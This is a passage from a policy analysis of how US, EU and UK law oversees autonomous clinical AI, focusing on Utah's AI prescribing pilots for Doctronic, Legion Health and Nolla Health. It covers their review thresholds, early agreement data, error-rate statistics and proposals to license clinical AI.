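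The FDA has said little about autonomous software that talks to patients. Covington points out that the January guidance covers only software for professionals and does not address patient-facing tools or AI. The best evidence of the FDA's approach is therefore its past decisions. It let IDx-DR report results on its own only for a narrow group of patients, and it let Sedasys operate only with an anaesthesia professional close by. The FDA tailored supervision to each product, which worked for devices with a single function. A chatbot that handles many medical complaints would need either a long list of such restrictions or a much narrower scope than its maker probably wants.

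Federal device law also puts few duties on the clinics that use the products. Hospitals must report to the FDA and the manufacturer any death that a device may have caused, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Physicians' offices are exempt. Device law does not require clinics to appoint competent overseers or to suspend software they have reason to distrust, both of which Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require.

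### State laws and the words they use

State laws fill some of this gap, but what they forbid varies by state. The statutes discussed here have all been enacted, but the Cicero Institute's licence for AI providers is a model bill, which has no legal force until a legislature passes it.

Some states ban AI from doing certain professional work. Illinois has the clearest wording, in a therapy law that took effect in August 2025. It bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, and AI may generate treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, bars companies from offering AI that is specifically programmed to provide mental health care that would require a licence if a person provided it. California's Assembly Bill 1979 covers much more of medicine but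 restricts only what AI does independently, so from January 2027 a clinic there could probably still use software that drafts medication orders for a doctor to sign.

Several laws require disclosure. Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The clinic can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exception makes sense if the provider reads carefully, but if she approves the message in a few seconds, the patient gets neither a proper check nor a warning, and may trust the message more as a result. Texas requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell the patient, even if they have reviewed the output.

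California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, also prohibits AI products from using terms or designs that imply a licensed professional is providing the care. This helps patients understand what they are using, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the AI.

Rules on human review are more demanding, and many of them apply to insurers. California's Senate Bill 1120 bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a physician or another qualified professional to make that decision. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a reviewer who denies a claim to use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. These laws could have helped the patient in AMIA's example of an insurer's denials. But they only cover refusals, so no insurance reviewer has to look at a harmful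 treatment that AI wrongly approves.

Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review the records that the AI creates, following standards set by the state medical board. The statute doesn't specify whether the review must come before treatment. This matters for software that acts alone, because reading the record a week after treatment could count as review without protecting the patient.

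The terms "independently", "review and approval" and "solely" in these statutes all depend on whether a human takes part. None of the statutes sets a minimum review time or requires a clinic to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A regulator could show that no one reviewed an order but would have trouble showing that someone reviewed it badly.

A few states loosen the rules temporarily. In Utah, a state office can suspend particular requirements for a company for a limited period, and the state's pilots of AI prescribing operate under such suspensions. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, created a programme that lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months. State waivers don't affect federal device law, so a company may still need the FDA's permission.

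### Hospital guidance and the United Kingdom

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions. In September 2025 it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements:

- policies and governance;
- patient privacy and transparency;
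- data security;
- ongoing quality monitoring;
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events;
- assessment of risk and bias;
- staff training.

A hospital that follows the Joint Commission's guidance would test the renewal software on its own patients and keep checking it afterwards. The guidance is voluntary, but if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, it would probably affect more hospitals than any single state law.

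In the United Kingdom, device law binds manufacturers, and since June 2025 it has included stricter rules on monitoring products after sale. Organisations that provide NHS care in England must follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, when they introduce health software. It requires a hazard log, a written safety case and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. These requirements resemble Liu and Liu's proposal, but the standard covers health software in general and has no autonomy levels.

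Newer British work on AI is advisory or experimental. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates devices, runs a testing programme called AI Airlock. In September 2025 it also launched a national commission, which will recommend a new framework for AI in health care but can't make law. NICE's conditions for DERM are recommendations too, though NHS buyers have strong reasons to follow them.

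### Who must oversee what

| Who | What they must do | Rule | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI medical devices in the EU | Design the system so people can monitor, override and stop it | AI Act, Article 14 | 2 August 2028, unless the device reform changes this |
| EU hospitals using those devices | Assign competent overseers, monitor, suspend if there is a risk, keep logs | AI Act, Article 26 | 2 August 2028, with the same caveat |
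| Makers and users of AI for uses listed in Annex III | The same duties, and tell the people affected | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Makers of device software in the US | Meet FDA requirements, including authorisation where the device's risk calls for it | Federal device law | In force |
| US hospitals | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | Federal device law | In force |
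| Illinois therapists | Review and approve AI treatment plans, and keep AI from treating clients | State therapy law | August 2025 |
| California clinics and health facilities | Keep AI from independently doing work that requires a licence | Assembly Bill 1979 | January 2027 |
| California clinics sending AI-written clinical messages | Add a disclaimer unless a licensed provider reviews the message | Assembly Bill 3030 | January 2025 |
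| Texas practitioners | Review records that AI creates, and disclose its use in diagnosis | Senate Bill 1188 | September 2025 |
| California health insurers | Have a qualified professional make decisions on medical necessity | Senate Bill 1120 | January 2025 |
| Organisations providing NHS care in England | Appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log and safety case | DCB0160 | In force |
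| US hospitals that choose to take part | Test AI locally, monitor it and train staff | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Voluntary since September 2025 |

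## Prescribing by AI in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend state rules for AI companies. It calls this "regulatory mitigation." According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement. For prescribing, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice or end it at any time. Agreements affect only Utah's own rules, so the FDA keeps its authority over devices and patients can still sue.

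The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes how a company gets an agreement with the office. The company submits a short proposal and then a long one, typically 20 to 50 pages, which outside clinical and technical reviewers assess. The office then tries to make the product fail before negotiating the agreement. After launch, the company reports data every month. It should also publish a quarterly report that compares how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other.

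Doctronic's proposal was only ten pages long, plus a list of drugs. It is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the agreement is titled a draft, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

### What the Doctronic agreement allows

The agreement lets Doctronic's software authorise a pharmacist to renew a prescription. The licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, as long as the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched". A doctor who put her name on thousands of renewals she hadn't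 read would normally risk discipline, but under this agreement she wouldn't risk it for that alone.

A patient who wants a renewal has to prove her identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. If the national pharmacy database shows a newer prescription or a different dose, the software sends the case to a clinician. Otherwise it asks why she takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. Lisinopril is on the list of permitted drugs, so the woman with the dry cough could use this service, and the question about side effects is most likely to reveal her cough.

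The agreement doesn't mention pregnancy in its list of questions or its escalation rules, even though lisinopril and several other drugs it covers can injure a fetus. The software may well ask about pregnancy anyway, but a safeguard this important should be a hard stop in the agreement.

### The three agreements compared

Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that uses AI, has a narrower agreement. It covers only patients who are stable on their current drugs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. A separate summary from the department gives the agreement rates that Legion must reach.

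Unlike the other two systems, Nolla Health's software diagnoses patients and starts treatment. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla's agreement excludes patients with a weakened immune system, among others. The table draws on the Doctronic contract, the state's accounts of Nolla and the third system, and press reports about Nolla.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
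|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Renew existing psychiatric prescriptions | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and issue first prescriptions |
| Drugs | 192 entries at signing, including lisinopril, apixaban and metformin; two since removed | Maintenance drugs such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant | Eight creams and gels |
| Exclusions | New drugs, changes to treatment, controlled substances | New drugs, dose changes, controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics | Under-18s, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, weakened immunity, organ impairment, all oral drugs |
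| Escalation triggers | Newer prescription on file, conflicting information, clinical complexity, possible complications, request from patient or pharmacist | Suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects, pregnancy, request from patient | Patient outside the permitted scope, poor response to treatment, request from patient |
| Prior review | First 250 patients at signing; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians checking each prescription |
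| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sampling after that | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

All three products start at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale and move to A3 when prior review ends.

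Nolla's lower threshold makes some sense, because a wrong acne cream does little harm and two dermatologists could easily grade the same face differently. The rule on hard stops also protects patients better than an agreement rate alone, because a program that agreed with physicians 99% of the time would still fail if it prescribed for one pregnant patient. The patient numbers are uncertain. HealthDay gives 400 for Nolla's second stage, but the company's medical adviser put it at about 500 in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The FAQ also requires 95% agreement "across hundreds of cases", which 100 patients would supply only if many of them got several prescriptions.

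The missing figure for Doctronic is harder to defend. Its drug list is by far the widest of the three and includes drugs that can cause fatal bleeding. The contract names physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum, so the office can decide for itself whether a result is good enough. The contract also sets no deadline for Doctronic to report an adverse outcome. In Nolla's pilot, by contrast, a severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and every prescription must then be reviewed in advance again.

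### The first 250 reviews and the current stage

Press accounts differ on how many Doctronic renewals a physician has to check before the software can send them itself. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. But the contract the parties had signed in October required doctors to check only the first 250 patients in total. The office has since changed the rule, and its FAQ now requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group before that group can advance, which is close to what Becker's reported.

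The change matters because patients won't request all drugs equally often. Only 5 of the 192 entries on the original list are in the class of clot-preventing drugs that includes apixaban. If patients had requested every entry equally often, six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have been for drugs in that class. Doctors could then have finished prior review after seeing almost no prescriptions for the most dangerous drugs. The list has nine classes, so if the office's medication groups match them, doctors will check 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250.

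Even so, the groups are broad. Renewals of a common blood-pressure drug could make up most of the 250 checked in the cardiovascular group, so a rarer drug in the same group could advance with hardly any of its own renewals checked.

In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic order, although the Associated Press reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. There has been no public sign of that move since. It is also unclear whether the pilot is still running. The contract's 12 months ended in late October 2026, and the office had to decide on any extension before then. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* lists new AI pilots on 5 October but no Doctronic extension up to 4 November. The contract allows only one extension, of up to 12 months, although the FAQ says the office may grant two.

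### Doctronic's first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes data the state released from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

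These percentages have different denominators, so they are easier to compare as counts out of 1,000 requests:

| What the software did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, wanted more information |
| Escalated the case (280) | 193 | 87, thought it overcautious |

The physicians therefore agreed with how the software handled about 85% of all requests. The 87 needless escalations took some time, but the 65 recommended renewals that the physicians disagreed with are a bigger concern because the software would have sent them without prior review. In its data sheet, as reported by TechTarget, the office said that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. That seems right, since looser escalation rules would probably reduce needless escalations but increase the number of renewals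 that physicians disagree with.

An agreement rate of 91% would fall below both Legion's threshold and Nolla's. It is also well below the 99.2% that Doctronic cited in its proposal. That figure came from the company's own study, which measured how often its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 500 urgent-care visits. Renewing a long-term drug is a different task, so the figure was not a good prediction of the pilot's results.

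The early signs about the risk of serious harm were reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

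The pilot has produced much less evidence of benefit. The office had heard that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages, and that the service sometimes took a more thorough medical history than usual. But the office planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. As long as a physician approves every order, the pilot can't show how much work the software would save if it sent renewals without that approval.

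### What the 91% measures

The 91% is how often a physician, given the information the software had collected, thought a renewal was appropriate. If the woman on lisinopril never mentioned her cough, the physician and the software would probably both approve the renewal, and the case would count as an agreement. The figure is therefore a better test of the software's decision than of its interview. Under the contract, reviewers are supposed to assess the accuracy of the medication history, but they can't do that well from the software's own notes. Follow-up calls to some of the patients would be a better check.

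The physicians also saw the software's recommendation, which may have influenced them. In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, wrong answers swayed dermatology physicians. The Doctronic contract doesn't require reviewers to be independent of the company. Nolla's prescriptions, however, need approval from two independent physicians, and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

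Judging the software also requires knowing how often doctors would agree with each other. Software that matched a physician 91% of the time would be doing about as well as could be expected if two physicians who independently read the same renewal requests agreed on 90% of them, but badly if they agreed on 99%. The state was therefore right to request a human comparison, though TechTarget's account of the five-month results doesn't include one.

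An estimate of the agreement rate is more precise when more cases are reviewed. A rate of 91% in 100 reviews is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 reviews, that range narrows to about 89% to 93%.

None of these figures measures what happened to patients. A physician can approve the renewal of a drug that later causes a bleed, or ask for a blood test that turns out normal. To find out whether the renewals cause harm, the state would have to follow patients afterward and compare them with similar people who renewed through a clinic.

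### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians review a number of renewals, *n*, and find no serious error. The software might be very safe, or it might have been lucky. If its true rate of serious error is *p*, the chance of a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. It is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rate of serious errors could therefore be as high as 1.2% after 250 reviews with no serious errors, or 0.3% after 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, but a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year with an error rate of 0.3% would make 300 serious errors a year.

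Rarer errors can easily escape both stages. The next table assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they see.

| True rate of serious error | Chance of none in the first 250 | Chance of none in the next 1,000 | Chance of none in either stage | Expected errors in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 61% | 14% | 8% | 200 |
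| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 37% | 29% | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 95% | 82% | 78% | 20 |

The two stages would almost certainly reveal a common fault, such as an error that affected one patient in 100. But an error that killed or badly injured one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear in either stage, and it would then harm about 20 people in every 100,000 renewals. Physicians would need to review about 15,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

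The calculation also assumes that the reviewed patients resemble later ones, but the first people to try an AI service may be younger and healthier. An update could also change the software. If reviewers recognised only half of the serious errors, both upper bounds would double, to 2.4% and 0.6%.

### Applying this to Legion's thresholds

Legion can advance with up to four disagreements in 250 requests, where agreement must exceed 98%, and up to nine in 1,000, where it must exceed 99%. With the maximum number of disagreements, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 3.6% in the first case and about 1.6% in the second.

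The thresholds also count every disagreement equally. A program that disagreed with physicians four times over whether to renew for 60 or 90 days would score 98.4% and pass, and so would one that renewed an antidepressant for four patients with signs of mania, which the drug can make worse. The state would presumably step in before the second program advanced, since it can end an agreement at any time, but it would be better to add a separate limit on severe errors to the test, as it did for Nolla.

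Legion's hard stops for mania and suicidal thoughts are the right kind of protection, but testing them on ordinary requests is slow. If one request in 500 came from a patient with early signs of mania, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 250 did. In that case, a perfect score on those 250 requests would be no evidence that the hard stop for mania worked.

Testing the software on simulated patients would be faster. If Legion gave its software 300 realistic cases of early mania and the software escalated all of them, the 3/*n* rule would put its miss rate below 1% for patients of that kind. If one request in 500 came from such a patient, the software would miss early mania in fewer than one in 50,000 requests overall. Reviewing 1,000 ordinary requests can't establish a rate nearly that low. Simulated patients may describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones do, so this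 test should supplement physicians' reviews. Utah already asks companies whose products use generative AI to hand over the cases they used to try to make the software fail, and Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. How well those cases test for rare dangers depends on how many involved patients the software should have refused.

### The licensing board's demand

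The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the office on 20 April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It also objected to treating renewals as routine, because it sees each one as an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on a poor treatment for years.

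The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the AI office and the licensing division answered that physicians were approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and the state had adopted many of their suggested changes. The directors described the board's role as advisory and invited it to examine the data and comment on future proposals. They also complained that the 11 of 14 board members who signed the letter should have acted in a public meeting.

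Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that the state had in essence told the board, "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." He was speaking only for himself.

The state had a fair reason not to suspend the pilot in April, because a physician could still stop any bad renewal. That reason doesn't apply once the software sends renewals by itself, which is the part of the plan the board objected to. The state said Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before the later phases, but the contract doesn't specify how much safety is enough.

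The board's case is also weak because it describes how a careful doctor renews a prescription, and many renewals don't get that care. The office later pointed out that in ordinary clinics, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests. If Doctronic would replace that kind of renewal, its software might ask patients more questions than they get now. Neither side had measured how often ordinary renewals go wrong.

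The dispute changed the programme. The board set up a working group that meets regularly with the office, and Nolla consulted the board before its pilot began. The office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

### Renewing without the full medical record

The pharmacy database that Doctronic checks shows which prescriptions a patient has collected, but not blood tests, hospital letters or a recent diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether the company should have to obtain the patient's full record. The office acknowledges that a patient might not mention a new pregnancy, kidney disease or a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, any of which could make a renewal unsafe.

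The office considered three options. The strictest would let the software renew prescriptions only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The loosest would change nothing. The office chose the middle option, under which Doctronic recommends retrieving the record or having the appointment, and asks patients why if they decline.

The memorandum's main argument is about access. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them would have no record to retrieve. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own files without asking the prescriber. Missed medication also does serious harm, and the memorandum cites an estimate linking it to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

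The office acknowledges that the comparison with pharmacists is limited, because a pharmacist meets the patient and may remember her, and because past records matter most in long-term illness. But it concludes that a strict rule would add little safety, partly because Doctronic's list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reason doesn't hold up, because in the same memorandum the office proposes that patients on apixaban have current laboratory results on file before each renewal, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, have a recent blood test. It also describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is on the list. The free appointment in the strictest option would have given patients without a record another way to qualify, so the office may have overstated that option's drawbacks, although some patients would have refused the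 appointment.

The extra safeguards in the memorandum are more convincing. Before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the software would ask about bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days and have her kidney function checked. For steroids such as prednisone, the software could never renew a short course, and long-term users would see a physician at 60 days and then every three months.

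These rules would replace vague triggers such as "clinical complexity" with specific, testable ones. The office's FAQ lists the new way of counting reviews and the removal of two drugs as changes to the contract, but it does not list these rules or the recommendation about records. The memorandum says the safeguards should become part of the agreement, so it is unclear whether they bind Doctronic yet.

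### Mello's criticisms and the pressure to expand

Michelle Mello, a Stanford legal scholar, published a commentary on the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of scope creep, because once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny than it faced at the start. She expected the pilot to lead to wider use of AI and wanted someone "firmly holding the reins" when it did.

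The contract gives her some support. The office's director can amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, without a public process or the board's approval. Doctronic also promises in the proposal to keep improving the AI, including by training it on clinical outcomes. The AI might therefore come to differ from the version that physicians reviewed at the start, and the contract doesn't require the company to repeat the first 250 reviews after a major update. A clean record from before an update would also be weak statistical evidence about the updated version.

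So far, changes to Doctronic's agreement have made it stricter, but the companies hope to expand what their AI does. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he foresees AI ordering tests and analysing the results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients. Nolla is exploring birth control, and its medical adviser hopes to treat acne patients from the age of 13.

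ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah expanded the programme in October, adding Nolla's pilot and two others, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. Outside evaluators will now run clinical and technical checks on new proposals, which Doctronic's agreement did not require. The office says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating fewer cases. But the first benchmark in Doctronic's agreement is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, and a company that wants to advance could easily take that as a reason to raise its approval rate.

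## Who may authorise and supervise clinical AI

The dispute over Doctronic was partly about who should decide whether software may renew prescriptions. Utah's AI office and the head of the state's licensing division made that decision without the medical licensing board. Other places could instead let a physician take charge of a system, a hospital committee grant it privileges, a regulator authorise it as a device, or a public body license it much as it licenses clinicians.

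| Model | Who grants authority | Who supervises daily | Evidence needed | Who can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named physician | The physician, in a written protocol | The same physician | Whatever satisfies her, on top of any device review | The physician or a regulator |
| Hospital privileges | A governance committee | Clinicians in the department | Results on the hospital's own patients | The committee |
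| Device authorisation | A regulator such as the FDA | Whoever the product's conditions specify | Studies of the product in its stated use | The regulator |
| Licence | A licensing board or federal office | A supervising clinician, at least at first | Exams, a supervised trial period and continuing results | The board or office |

These models can overlap. A hospital can refuse to use a device the FDA has authorised, and a physician can refuse to supervise software her hospital has approved.

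### A physician with a written protocol

US states already regulate clinicians who work under a physician. Nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, can diagnose and prescribe, but states differ in how much supervision they require. Morrell and colleagues based their 2022 proposal on three states. At the time, Massachusetts let nurse practitioners work without a physician, Arkansas required a collaborative agreement with one, and Florida required a supervisory protocol. These documents set out what the nurse may do, which drugs she may prescribe and how closely the physician oversees her.

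Under the proposal, the FDA would assign each autonomous product to one of three matching groups. An independent product could perform its FDA-cleared tasks without a physician. Under a collaborative protocol, a physician would decide how much of the product's work to check. If the software diagnosed ear infections and prescribed antibiotics, she might read every tenth prescription and all of those for children. Under a supervisory protocol, the physician would have to review every decision before it took effect. This is stricter than the Florida rule it is based on, which requires the physician to supervise the course of treatment.

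Morrell and colleagues suggest using IMDRF's risk categories to set the minimum level of oversight. Software that treats a serious condition would need at least a collaborative protocol, and software that treats a critical one would always need a supervisory protocol. The lisinopril renewal would probably fall in the first group, but a chatbot that patients use on their own, like Doctronic's, could fall in the second and never move beyond prior review. They also propose that oversight decrease as the evidence for a product improves, but they give no method for weighing good evidence against high risk.

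If patients complained or the software deviated from its protocol, a regulator could revoke the protocol and, if necessary, the physician's right to supervise such products. State medical boards seem the natural choice of regulator, though Morrell and colleagues aren't sure the boards would be willing or able to do this. Alternatively, Medicare could pay only for products that follow a protocol, and a physician who billed for one that didn't could be liable for fraud. This would do little to deter a service whose patients pay for it themselves.

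### Privileges from a hospital

A surgeon's state licence lets her operate, but each hospital decides which operations she may perform there, a process called *privileging*. The hospital reviews her results and can suspend a privilege without affecting her licence. A hospital could treat software the same way, for example by letting a program renew prescriptions for lisinopril but not apixaban.

Some hospitals already have a committee that could authorise and supervise clinical AI. Cheney, an editor at HealthLeaders, reports that UMass Memorial Health's AI governance committee includes clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists and people who work on health equity. The AMA has published an eight-step guide for hospitals that want to set up something similar, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*.

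The main advantage of supervision by a hospital committee is that it can use local evidence. Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that the Epic Sepsis Model shows why a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results on a hospital's own patients. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A committee can also have the software switched off without waiting for a regulator.

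However, a committee can't watch the software every day, so it has to give that job to someone in the department. The committee also belongs to an organisation that may save money when software replaces staff time. Privileging doesn't protect a patient who renews her prescription through an app at home, because no hospital is involved.

### Proposals for a licence

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing generative AI. (Carmel Shachar also co-wrote the nurse practitioner proposal.) They think the device rules suit narrow tools from a single manufacturer. A generative system may start as one company's model, which a second company adapts and others extend with plug-ins, so it is unclear who answers for the whole. Penn LDI summarises how the licence would work:

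1. The software passes a test of each skill it needs, as in a board examination.
2. It works under supervision at an accredited health system, as in a residency.
3. It receives a licence that lists its functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with guidance on how clinicians should supervise each function.
4. Each hospital decides which of the licensed functions to allow.
5. The software repeats updated tests every year and reports its clinical results. A board can put it on probation, require a fix, or suspend or revoke its licence.

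Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme. The FDA could keep its review before sale, so companies would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. The proposal therefore uses parts of all four models. It is much more demanding than the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. Bressman (2026) also criticises Utah's approach, calling it "a flawed regulatory playbook" in the full title of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

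Bergman published a similar plan in *JAMA* in April 2026 with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. Its certification would bind the states. An AI would have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would need renewal every year or two, and might initially let the AI take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.

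Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, so some AI has to work with little or no supervision. His example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. But somebody would have to review the AI's cases there during its supervised period. Doctors elsewhere could do this remotely, though they would come from the same limited pool of physicians.

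The Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), would move faster. A state would license the company that runs the AI, starting with a provisional two-year licence, and would decide on each complete application within 90 days. A licence could cover fully autonomous treatment of critical conditions. The governor would appoint the 11 members of a new board and could remove them at any time. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds majority, so if all 11 voted, four members could block it. The Cicero Institute wants to stop human clinicians from using safety rules to protect their incomes, which is a fair concern. But it seems wrong for a safety regulator to need more votes to restrict AI than to permit it, even after discovering a danger.

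Nurses and physicians quoted in AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* object that the bill could weaken patient protections and let AI take over work that licensed clinicians now do. AFT is a union that represents nurses, so it has an interest too.

### Whether software is like a trainee

Both the protocol and the licence borrow from the way people become clinicians. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

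1. Clinicians with less training than a specialist can treat patients safely within a defined scope.
2. They are safe because of exams, supervised practice, limits on scope and the threat of discipline.
3. These safeguards would work about as well on software.
4. Software that passes through them should therefore receive similar authority.

Decent evidence supports the first premise. Morrell and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that letting nurse practitioners work independently increased access to care without reducing its quality. The AMA has long opposed this independence, so it would reject the analogy at the outset.

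The second premise overlooks the experience people have beyond what an exam tests. A nurse practitioner who passes an exam has also spent years with patients, and will probably notice that someone looks grey and breathless even if no question covered it. Her exam result is a useful guide to her other abilities because people who have the tested abilities tend to have the others too. Software can answer exam questions very well and still fail to ask about a cough. The supervised period is a better test for software, if it includes enough patients of the relevant kinds.

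The first of four objections to the third premise is *scale*. A nurse practitioner who sees 20 patients a day and has a bad habit that harms one in 500 would harm about 10 patients in a working year. Software with the same fault that sees 1,000 patients a day, every day of the year, would harm about 730.

Proponents can fairly reply that scale doesn't increase the harm done before a fault is discovered, as long as the physician's sample grows with the service. If she reads one in ten of the cases handled by the software and by the nurse practitioner, each will have harmed about 10 patients, on average, before she sees the first example. This takes five days with the software and a year with the nurse practitioner. But scale does make any delay after discovery much more harmful. If the fault took two weeks to fix, the software would harm another 28 patients, while the nurse practitioner would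 probably harm none.

The second objection is that software repeats the same error everywhere it is used. Nurse practitioners have different bad habits, so a patient who gets poor advice from one may get good advice from another, but two clinics that use the same program would give her the same wrong answer. However, one correction to the program can fix the fault in every clinic, whereas retraining one nurse practitioner does nothing for the others.

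Updates are a harder problem. A nurse practitioner's abilities change little from month to month, but a company can replace its model overnight, and the old version's exam result may not apply to the new one. Annual tests could leave a faulty update in use for months. Morrell and colleagues propose that the FDA reconsider a learning product's level of oversight only if a change both falls outside the maker's advance plan and gives the product a new intended use. An update that made the renewal software worse at detecting coughs would not meet the second condition. The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests after every significant update. Software can retake an exam in hours, so in this respect it would be easier to license than a person.

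Finally, *nobody can discipline software* in the ordinary sense. Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* argues that the important question is whether AI can be held accountable like a physician, which no exam can settle. It also says some decisions should stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. Bressman and colleagues would reply that a board can still suspend the software, require a fix and publish the result. Those steps do most of what discipline does for patients, but they can't deter a program that has no career to lose. Any deterrent has to work on the company, so the Cicero bill is right to make the company the licence holder. But a company may earn enough from a careless product to accept the risk of losing its licence.

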